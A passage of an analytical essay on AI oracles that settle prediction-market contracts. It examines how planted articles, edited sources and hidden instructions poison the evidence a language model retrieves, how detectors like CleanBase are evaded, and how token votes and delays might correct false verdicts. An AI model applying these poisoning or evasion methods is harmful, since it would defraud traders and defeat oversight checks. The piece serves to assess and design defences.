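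A simpler version would remove the documents one at a time and check whether the verdict changes, which should expose a lone forgery that decides the outcome. But Dahal and Xiong found that with five forgeries on the second set of questions, a single one was enough to produce the attacker's answer in 91 of 92 successful attacks. When several forgeries can each do this, removing one would not change the verdict. The test would also flag the first true report of a resignation, because that report would change the verdict on its own.

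These experiments used general-knowledge questions, and most of the models were small or old. Detection rates could be quite different on news. The tests against informed attackers are more useful to an oracle's designer because they show specific ways to evade a detector, and these do not depend much on the subject of the questions.

### New websites and late edits

An oracle can also check how old a website is and when a page last changed. A site registered last week that reports a minister's resignation before anyone else deserves suspicion, and so does a map that changes hours before a contract's deadline. A program would have needed earlier copies of the map to notice the edit at Myrnohrad.

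Nobody seems to have published detection rates for these signals in an AI oracle. An attacker could probably avoid the age check easily by buying an old domain or paying an established small site to run her article. Caldarelli describes a similar weakness in oracles that represent a reporter's reputation with tokens, which the reporter can sell and a thief can steal. Late edits are harder to disguise if the oracle kept earlier copies of the page, but an attacker could edit it days in advance or during a routine update.

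Genuine evidence is often late as well. The Fed's announcement appears on its website only when the decision is made, and a report that a minister resigned at 11 p.m. can't appear before then. If the oracle treats every late change as suspicious, it will delay settling the contracts whose outcome was in doubt until the end, which are often the ones people trade most.

### A verdict that contradicts the price

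Traders have money at stake, so a market's price is some evidence of what happened. The overseer in UMA's truth bot therefore checks the bot's answer against the live Polymarket price. If the price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome, the overseer marks the answer as unsafe and sends the question back for another attempt. According to UMA, this can catch a bad price from Binance or a garbled sports feed, because the resulting answer conflicts with the odds.

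The check targets the most profitable kind of attack. In the resignation example, Yes shares cost 5 cents, which implies a 95% chance of No. If the attacker's forged article led the bot to answer Yes, the overseer would reject the answer.

She could get past the check by raising the price of Yes above 15 cents. Suppose traders are offering 200,000 shares at prices from 5 to 15 cents, with an average of 10. Buying them all costs her $20,000, but she wants the shares anyway, since they pay $200,000 if her attack works. That is $10,000 more than she would spend at 5 cents a share, so her attack must be five percentage points more likely to succeed for her to break even. Other traders might sell her more shares and push the price back down, so she would try to buy just before the overseer checks the price. That would be harder if the overseer used an average price over several hours, as it was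 for the bitcoin contracts.

Prices also reflect how traders expect the oracle to rule. Traders have reason to buy Yes shares if they believe the forged article, or if they recognise the forgery but expect the model to accept it. Their buying would bring the price into line with the false verdict. In the Paris case, anyone who saw the thermometer reach 22°C would have expected the contract to pay on that figure, whatever had caused the reading. A price check just before settlement would therefore have found nothing unusual, although the winning shares had cost about half a cent before the spike.

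The check works best when traders know something that the oracle's evidence lacks, and when they expect someone to correct a false verdict. If the model's answer is final, honest traders may be unwilling to bet against a verdict they know is wrong. UMA has also considered starting the bot only once the market's odds suggest that it is ready to settle. A trader could then influence both when the bot looks for evidence and whether its answer passes the check.

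### Unusual positions

An attacker's trades may reveal the attack. Someone who plants evidence usually wants to hold a lot of cheap shares first, so a platform could look for large purchases of shares in an unlikely outcome shortly before settlement. The Paris trader who made 180 times the stake fits this description.

The study of bitcoin contracts by Dai and colleagues suggests that trading data contain a signal, since heavy late trading often coincided with upsets. But they identified suspicious wallets only afterwards, from profits over several contracts. This method could miss someone who poisons an oracle, because they may need to profit from only one contract.

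An informed attacker would spread her purchases over many wallets and several weeks. A trader who bought her shares honestly and decided to cheat later would leave no unusual purchase. False alarms are also likely, because a well-informed trader who hears of a resignation early would buy as a forger would. A platform may want to investigate the well-informed trader for insider trading, but her contract should still pay.

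### Nine attacks among 509 alarms

Attacks on any particular market are probably rare, so even a good detector will mostly flag markets that nobody attacked. Suppose a platform settles 10,000 markets and attackers target ten of them. A detector that catches 90% of attacks will flag nine of those ten. If it also has a 5% false-alarm rate, it will flag about 500 of the other 9,990 markets. Fewer than one in 50 of the roughly 509 alarms will be an attack.

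The table shows what happens under other assumptions. The assumptions in its last two rows are that the detectors' errors are independent and that all ten attacks are on the 500 largest markets.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 47% |
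| Two detectors with 5% false alarms, both of which must sound | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| 5% false alarms, checking only the 500 largest markets | 9 | 25 | 27% |

Reducing false alarms changes these shares greatly, but catching the tenth attack would barely affect them. Checking only large markets is probably the easiest improvement, since small ones offer little to steal. However, attackers would then look for markets just below the cut-off. Requiring two alarms is riskier than it looks in the table, because an attacker needs to evade only one detector.

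The published rates need converting before anyone applies them to markets. *CleanBase*'s 1.9% false-alarm rate is per document, not per contract. If a packet held ten genuine documents, each with an independent 1.9% chance of being flagged, the packet would have about a 17% chance of triggering a false alarm. On the Natural Questions collection, which has 2.68 million documents, *CleanBase*'s 1.8% false-alarm rate means roughly 48,000 flagged documents. If someone had planted 500 forgeries there, as in one of the paper's examples, about one in 100 flagged documents would be a forgery.

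The 90% detection rate is also optimistic against an attacker who knows the system. If attackers evaded detection as often as the fully informed attacker evaded *CleanBase*, the platform would catch, on average, 0.4 of the ten attacks and still have the same 500 false alarms.

### What review and delay cost

A detector can still be useful when most of its alarms are false. If each review costs $50, the 509 reviews cost about $25,000, or roughly $2,800 for each attack caught, whereas a single false verdict in the resignation example would send $1 million to the wrong people. The greater difficulty is that someone has to do the reviews and stay attentive through more than 50 innocent cases for each attack.

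On Polymarket, a dispute delays settlement by several days. The spokeswoman's figure of 0.2% would mean 20 token votes for every 10,000 contracts, so sending all 509 alarms to a vote would mean about 25 times as many votes. Kota's rule would escalate about 5,300 contracts. In return, reviewers would see many accidental errors, which were far more common in Kota's test than attacks are in this example. A false alarm about an attack can therefore still prevent a wrong payout.

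Traders lose little in interest during the delay. At 5% a year, $1 million held for five days would have earned about $700. They may care more about being unable to place their next bet, particularly on markets that last only a few hours. A delay of several days would defeat the purpose of a five-minute bitcoin contract.

Declining to answer can also make a defence look better than it is. Dahal and Xiong tested a version of TrustRAG, a system that filters suspicious documents and tries to resolve contradictions. On one set of questions with one planted document, answers endorsing the attacker's claim fell from 35 to 11 out of 100. But on 200 questions from the same collection with no attack, the model that graded the answers could not determine whether 147 of them were correct. If many of those answers were vague, a similar oracle would send most of its contracts to review even when nobody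 had attacked them.

Merely telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence was worse. Endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on that set of questions and from 42 to 55 on another. The model was Llama-3-8B, which is small and old, and the newer models in Bi and colleagues' tests mostly responded better to a warning. An operator would have to test the instruction on the model it uses.

### Setting off alarms on purpose

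An attacker can also set off the detector deliberately. A trader who is about to lose may prefer a delay or a refund to a correct verdict, and triggering an alarm is usually easier than producing a false answer. The text that had a 3% chance of fooling all three models has a 66% chance of fooling at least one. If a split vote led to refunds, the text would often get the trader's money back.

An attacker who holds almost worthless shares can gain from delay alone. When the contract goes to review, traders are no longer sure how it will resolve, so the shares may recover to a few cents, and she can sell them before the reviewers decide.

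An attacker can also make filters discard honest evidence. A hidden instruction in a comment under a genuine article might cause a filter to reject the article. Several lightly edited copies of a true report might lead a program like *CleanBase* to delete the original along with the copies. Dahal and Xiong mention earlier research on "blocker documents", which disrupt retrieval without promoting any particular answer.

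A price check is more expensive to abuse. To block a correct Yes verdict from UMA's bot, a trader would have to keep the price of No at 85 cents or more. Anyone who knew the truth could sell her No shares at that price, and she would lose everything she paid for them when the contract resolved to Yes.

On a larger scale, an attacker could plant suspicious material about hundreds of contracts that she has no stake in. Reviewers would have less time for the one she cares about, and the platform might raise its alarm threshold in response, making her forgery more likely to pass. This would cost her little if a language model wrote the material. Unlike someone who disputes an answer on UMA, she would not have to risk a bond to trigger an automatic alarm with a planted page, and the platform might never learn who she was.

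## Human reviewers and token votes as the last check

When an alarm or a dispute stops a payout, somebody has to decide how the contract settles. At Kalshi, staff decide. On Polymarket, holders of UMA's tokens usually decide by vote, and their votes are public. No AI oracle settles Polymarket's contracts, so these votes cover ordinary disputes, but they give some idea of whether a token vote would correct a verdict based on poisoned inputs.

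### How token holders decide

UMA token holders argue about a disputed contract on the chat platform Discord and post links to support their case. They then vote in secret, with each vote weighted by the tokens behind it. When polling ends, UMA reveals the votes and penalises voters in the minority.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, explains that the penalty makes every voter want to end up in the majority, so each has to guess what the others will choose. The truth is the most natural answer for strangers to converge on, or what game theorists call a Schelling point. The losers' tokens go to the winners, so if someone buys tokens to force a false verdict, other holders can profit by voting for the true one, provided each expects the rest to do the same.

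This rewards voting for the truth only when voters expect the truth to win. Suppose a holder is sure that the answer is No but thinks Yes has a 60% chance of winning. If the penalty and the reward are equal, she does better by voting Yes. Several people told DL News that the system discourages holders from voting for what they believe. XTB's *Deväť krypto veľrýb ovláda sporné stávky na Polymarkete za miliardy dolárov*, a broker's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, adds that small holders may end up guessing how the largest ones will vote. Secret ballots don't prevent this, because a holder can announce her choice. Barron's (2026) describes a market that seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced support for Yes on Discord.

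A crude forgery should fail under these rules because voters would expect each other to see through it, but a convincing one might succeed even if many voters doubted it, as long as they thought the others believed it. The discussion is also a convenient place to post the forgery. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that his team had noticed more spam in the comments on prediction markets.

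### The minerals market

In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Traders had bet about $7 million on it. The price of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, according to CoinDesk (2025), and the contract resolved Yes, although the two countries had reached no official agreement.

*A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) blames a wallet called BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens, making it one of the five largest voters. The owner had started buying more than a year earlier, and the tokens would have cost over $2 million. Gensyn says a single holder controlled more than 25% of UMA's tokens. That figure is probably a share of the votes cast, and the owner may also have used other wallets.

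Even with 25% of the vote, the holder needed about a third of the remaining votes to reach a majority. Astral Codex Ten suggests that these came from voters who weren't following closely. In February, when a deal had seemed close, the oracle had decided that the apparent agreement didn't count. In March, a group of Yes holders waited until Polymarket's employees were out of the office and few people were voting, then flooded the oracle with calls to resolve Yes. They argued that the February agreement had qualified after all, and the inattentive voters went along with it. The column considers this the only case in which the oracle "genuinely broke down".

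Both explanations could be true, but the second is more worrying for an AI oracle's dispute layer. If it is right, many voters accepted a bad argument because people with a stake in the outcome kept repeating it, much as search models accept a claim that appears on several pages written by one person.

UMA's supporters deny that this was an attack, and the amounts involved partly support their view. The contract's largest winner made just over $55,000. If that person also owned the $2 million in tokens, which nobody has shown, a 2.75% fall in the token's price would have wiped out the profit. During a later dispute, Lambur told DL News that manipulation would make the token worthless, so holders have a strong reason to be honest. That reason weakens as the bet gets larger. A holder with $2 million in tokens who stood to collect $1 million from a false verdict would profit unless the token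 lost at least half its value.

Polymarket said that the contract had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification", but it refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure. It promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat. Mint reports that Polymarket has overruled UMA on rare occasions. Here it let the verdict stand, so a trader who lost money to a forged article couldn't count on the company to step in after a bad vote.

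### Who holds the votes

A Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, carried by Mint, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. It linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. UMA doesn't forbid voting on a contract you have money on, and at least one voter did so in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, or nearly one in five.

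Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* attributes effective control of Polymarket disputes to nine anonymous wallets. Gensyn mistakenly credits this finding to the Journal. According to XTB, these wallets cast about half of the tokens voted over three years, although more than 6,400 accounts took part in at least one dispute. The nine nearly always voted the same way and were nearly always on the winning side. Their winning record is weak evidence of accuracy, because wallets with half the votes will usually win when they agree, whatever the truth is.

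Barron's found conflicts of interest far more often than the Journal did. In a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA voters had resolved over four months, 36 involved voters with active bets on the outcome. The higher rate may come from the later period or from better matching of wallets to accounts. In all 36 cases the vote agreed with the bet. Some agreement would be expected even from honest voters, since someone who reads the rules as favouring No has good reason both to buy No and to vote No. But a voter with money on a contract also has a reason to ignore new evidence against her side, which matters because exposing a forgery depends on voters changing their minds.

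One such voter, known as Scout, defended the practice. He sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a startup to which holders delegate their votes, until it fired him in April over allegations of market manipulation. He denied the allegations but acknowledged that he routinely bet on contracts while voting on them. He said that voters without a stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, whereas bettors do the research. He may be right about the research, but a bettor who discovers that the decisive article is fake will publicise the forgery only if the truth favours her bet.

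James Fry, a spokesman for UMA's foundation, told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket's spokeswoman said that UMA spreads authority across a transparent framework instead of giving it to a single decision maker. Her claim is hard to accept given the Journal's figures on the ten largest wallets. The figures don't refute Fry's claim, because concentrated votes and conflicts of interest show only that manipulation would be easy.

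By Bloomberg's count, the voters decided 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, and traders had exchanged more than $1 billion on them. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, said in March that improvements were "coming soon", but Eigen Labs, which was supposed to help redesign the process, told Bloomberg that the work was on hold, according to XTB. Six firms have audited Polymarket's new smart contracts, which carry a bug bounty of up to $5 million, The Block reports. These measures protect the code but don't change who votes or what the voters read.

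### Gensyn's case for a higher threshold

Gensyn proposes to keep a token vote but make it much harder to overturn the first answer, which a language model would supply. The company runs Delphi and is developing its own oracle, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument is mathematical and readers can check it.

Let ε be the probability that the model's verdict is wrong, and α the share of the vote needed to overturn it. Suppose an attacker controls some of the votes and everyone else votes for the truth. If the model is right, the attacker needs a share α to overturn its verdict. If the model is wrong in her favour, she needs more than 1 − α, which leaves the honest voters with less than the α they need to correct it.

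Gensyn scores each route by multiplying the chance that it is open by how easy it is, where "ease" means one minus the share of votes required. The system's vulnerability is the larger of the two scores:

max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}.

With an error rate of 5% and a simple majority, the scores are 0.475 for overturning a correct verdict and 0.025 for protecting a wrong one. Raising the threshold α lowers the first score and raises the second, so the best threshold is where they are equal. Setting (1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα gives α = 1 − ε, and the vulnerability is then ε(1 − ε). At ε = 5%, overturning a correct verdict takes 95% of the vote and both scores are 0.0475. Gensyn calls this "under 5% worst-case exposure", but the score is an index of how easy an attack is, not the probability that it succeeds.

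The result requires what Gensyn calls credible neutrality, which means that, given the truth and the state of the world, the verdict doesn't depend on who has bet what. A human proposer on UMA sees the bets and may hold some, so this condition fails. An attacker could then choose whether the first answer was right or wrong, and the vulnerability would be the larger of α and 1 − α. A threshold of one half minimises this, giving a vulnerability of one half. So UMA's simple majority is already the best rule for a first answer that bettors can influence.

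A model has to be accurate as well as neutral. Gensyn gives the example of a potato, which has no interest in anyone's bets but can't tell whether it rained. Current systems may not reach 95% accuracy. Chainlink's test system, at 89.3%, would justify a threshold of about 89%, and Kota's majority vote would justify one of about 83%.

Gensyn refines the threshold in two ways. The first applies when a question has several wrong answers and an attacker must choose one in advance, so she benefits only if the model makes that particular mistake. If ε* is the probability of that mistake, the best threshold becomes (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + ε*). With six possible outcomes and a 5% error rate spread evenly over the five wrong ones, ε* is 1% and the threshold rises to about 99%. A Yes-or-No contract has only one wrong answer, so its threshold doesn't change. The second refinement sets each contract's threshold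 from the model's stated confidence. A model that is 98% confident would get a threshold of 98%, provided that it is right 98% of the time when it states that confidence.

### A planted article and the 95% threshold

Poisoning gets around this protection without violating neutrality. Gensyn's "state of the world" covers every trace of evidence about the event, including forged articles. A model that reads a forgery without knowing about the forger's bet is still credibly neutral under Gensyn's definition, because the bet affects the answer only through the article.

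The 5% error rate is an average across contracts, probably estimated from past questions that nobody attacked. If an attacker plants a convincing forgery, the model's chance of being wrong on that contract may be close to 100%. The best threshold for that contract would then be close to zero, but the designer fixed it at 95% before anyone knew about the forgery. The attacker therefore needs only a little over 5% of the vote to protect the false verdict, compared with half under UMA's present rule.

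The table applies Gensyn's formula to a single contract at different error rates.

| Chance that the model is wrong on this contract | Vulnerability with a simple majority | Vulnerability with a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 34% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The higher threshold is better until the error rate passes about 34%, and worse after that. Against coordinated web pages, which seem to fool many models a third to a half of the time, the 95% rule would be at least roughly as vulnerable as UMA's. Against someone who controls the resolution source, it would be nearly twice as vulnerable.

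The 5% of votes needed to block a decision is easy to find among UMA's voters. UMA.rocks alone accounted for 8% of the vote in recent disputes, according to Mint. The attacker may not need any tokens, since any large voter who holds the winning shares has the same reason to uphold the verdict. Honest disagreement could also keep a vote below 95%. In the dispute over the Israel–Hezbollah cease-fire, 87% of the tokens backed the winning side, which would still have fallen short.

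Gensyn's refinements don't help much against a forger, who steers the model's errors toward the one wrong answer she wants. Tying the threshold to the model's confidence could make matters worse, because a good forgery tends to make the model very confident. If the model is 99% confident in a false verdict, just over 1% of the vote can keep that verdict in place.

The theorem still holds under its assumptions, but it concerns only the capture of votes. Most contracts will never be targeted with a forged article, and for those a 95% threshold helps protect against vote capture. It would have made the minerals vote, for example, far harder to win if a model had first answered No. But attackers choose both the contract and the method. Blocking vote-buying makes poisoning more attractive, and the same threshold then makes a poisoned answer harder to overturn.

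Gensyn recognises that one corrupted source can corrupt the verdict, gives the Paris thermometer as an example, and leaves the full treatment to a later post. It also suggests a series of appeals, in which a trader could pay for a more expensive model to review the verdict before any token vote. This would help if the first model had misread the evidence, but it would help against poisoned evidence only if the second model gathered its own, preferably later and from other sources.

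A platform could also require a 95% vote to uphold a complaint that the model misread its evidence, but only a simple majority for a complaint that the evidence was forged. Losing traders would then allege forgery every time, and someone would have to decide which allegations were serious.

### Language models on disputed contracts

If the voters are the weak point, a language model might also do their job. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested this on disputed Polymarket contracts. Of the 140,582 events they downloaded by late October 2025, 558 had at least one dispute, and they kept the 259 of those that had reached a final resolution. Five models with web search each answered every question three times, and the researchers took each model's majority answer. They told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision.

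| Model | Agreement with the final resolution | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o with built-in search | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Many of the disputed questions may have been easy, which would make the nearly 90% agreement on them less impressive. Wen and colleagues give "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved" as a typical history. On Polymarket, that sequence means nobody challenged the second proposal, so a token vote didn't decide the contract. UMA says most disputes arise because someone proposed an answer too early, and the answer may have been obvious by the time of the second proposal. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the 259 contracts went to a decisive vote, or how the models did on those.

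The models may also have seen the answers, because they searched the live web after the disputes were over and the only safeguard against reading later pages was an instruction not to. They were also scored against the recorded verdict, which can be wrong. On the minerals contract, a model that correctly answered No would have lost a point.

Nobody planted evidence for these models, so the study doesn't show whether they would catch a forgery that had fooled an AI oracle. The high consistency of Qwen and Claude isn't reassuring here, because a model that reads the same forged page three times may well give the same wrong answer each time.

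In a second experiment, four models predicted from a contract's rules alone whether anyone would dispute it. On 1,098 contracts, half of them disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A platform therefore couldn't rely on a model to identify, from the rules alone, which contracts need extra scrutiny.

### Reviewers who read the same pages

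Human reviewers can repeat a model's mistake if they start from its evidence packet. The false article in *Synthetic Web* hardly misled people who had a search tool, whereas the annotators who judged documents in *SilentRetrieval* missed the majority of the most natural forgeries. The samples and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the most likely explanation is that the first group could check other sources. A reviewer who opens the forged report of a minister's resignation may be no better than the model at spotting the fake, but she can telephone the minister's office to check.

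It would make sense, then, for reviewers to search for themselves before they see the model's packet or verdict. A platform can require this of employees but not of anonymous token holders, who may form their view from whichever links appear on Discord.

Even a diligent reviewer has to follow the contract. In a dispute over whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, had sold any in May 2026, UMA's voters upheld No despite a backlash. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that a trader who said he had lost $500,000 argued before the vote that the voters had to respect the rules "as written by Polymarket". By the same reasoning, they would have had to follow the rules in the Paris case even if they had been certain that someone had heated the thermometer.

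Many large disputes are about what a market's rules mean. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes one over whether an interim agreement met a requirement of "permanent" peace. Voters who settle such disputes get practice in interpreting contracts but little in detecting forgeries. A critic quoted in The Defiant's *Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* wants "deterministic settlement" to replace the voters. Fixed code would end arguments about interpretation, but it would automatically pay out on a false reading.

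A dispute layer corrects a poisoned verdict only if somebody challenges it in time. Suppose that traders notice and challenge 80% of false verdicts, and that voters correct 90% of those. The system then reverses 72% of false verdicts. In the earlier example of the minister, the attacker needed a 7% chance of a false verdict to break even, and would now need 25%. If traders notice and challenge only 30%, the system reverses 27% and the attacker needs less than 10%. Few people watch obscure contracts, so getting more people to check them may do more good than improving the vote.

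### Waiting before payment

A delay gives people time to notice an error and the source time to correct it. 404 Media reported that the false advance on ISW's map disappeared only after the bet had resolved.

To see how much waiting could matter, suppose publishers or rivals correct half of the remaining false reports every 12 hours, and the oracle checks the reports again just before payment and follows any correction. The correction rate is invented because nobody seems to have measured it for planted evidence. The table again uses the resignation example and assumes the attacker holds her shares to the end.

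| Wait before payment | False reports corrected in time | Chance of a false verdict needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11% | 8% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 75% | 28% |
| 48 hours | 94% | Over 100%, so the attack can't pay |

At these rates, UMA's usual two-hour window would achieve little, but a two-day window would make the attack unprofitable. This assumes that every false report is eventually corrected. If four in ten never are, perhaps because they appear on obscure sites that the attacker owns, she would need no more than a 17.5% chance, however long the platform waited.

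The rules also have to allow for corrections. A contract that pays if a map shows red at any moment before the deadline still pays after the mapmaker withdraws the red as a mistake. The rules could instead let a correction published within two days replace the original. They would need to distinguish corrections from later events, because a minister's resignation on Saturday shouldn't make a contract with a Friday deadline resolve to Yes.

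Polymarket made a related change when it switched to average prices for its short cryptocurrency contracts. Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine* gives the averaging period as 30 seconds for five-minute contracts, half the figure in the study by Dai and colleagues, and 60 seconds for longer ones. It adds that too long a period can include price movements after the moment traders thought they were betting on. Waiting for a text to be corrected avoids this problem if the oracle's question still refers to the original date.

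Delaying the payment isn't enough if trading continues. XTB notes that when a market stays open during a UMA vote, people can bet millions on which way the large holders seem to be leaning. An attacker could also use this time to sell her shares before a false verdict is corrected. Suppose the model returns a false Yes on the minister, and other traders will pay 60 cents a share while payment is delayed. If the attacker can sell her million shares at that price, she collects $600,000. When the verdict is reversed, she keeps the money and the buyers take the loss.

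A platform could prevent this by stopping trade as soon as the model gives its verdict. Honest traders would then be unable to sell until the wait was over, but many would accept a day's delay on a contract that had run for months. Stopping trade would not help if the forged article had already raised the price before the oracle read it, because the attacker could sell then and profit without any verdict.
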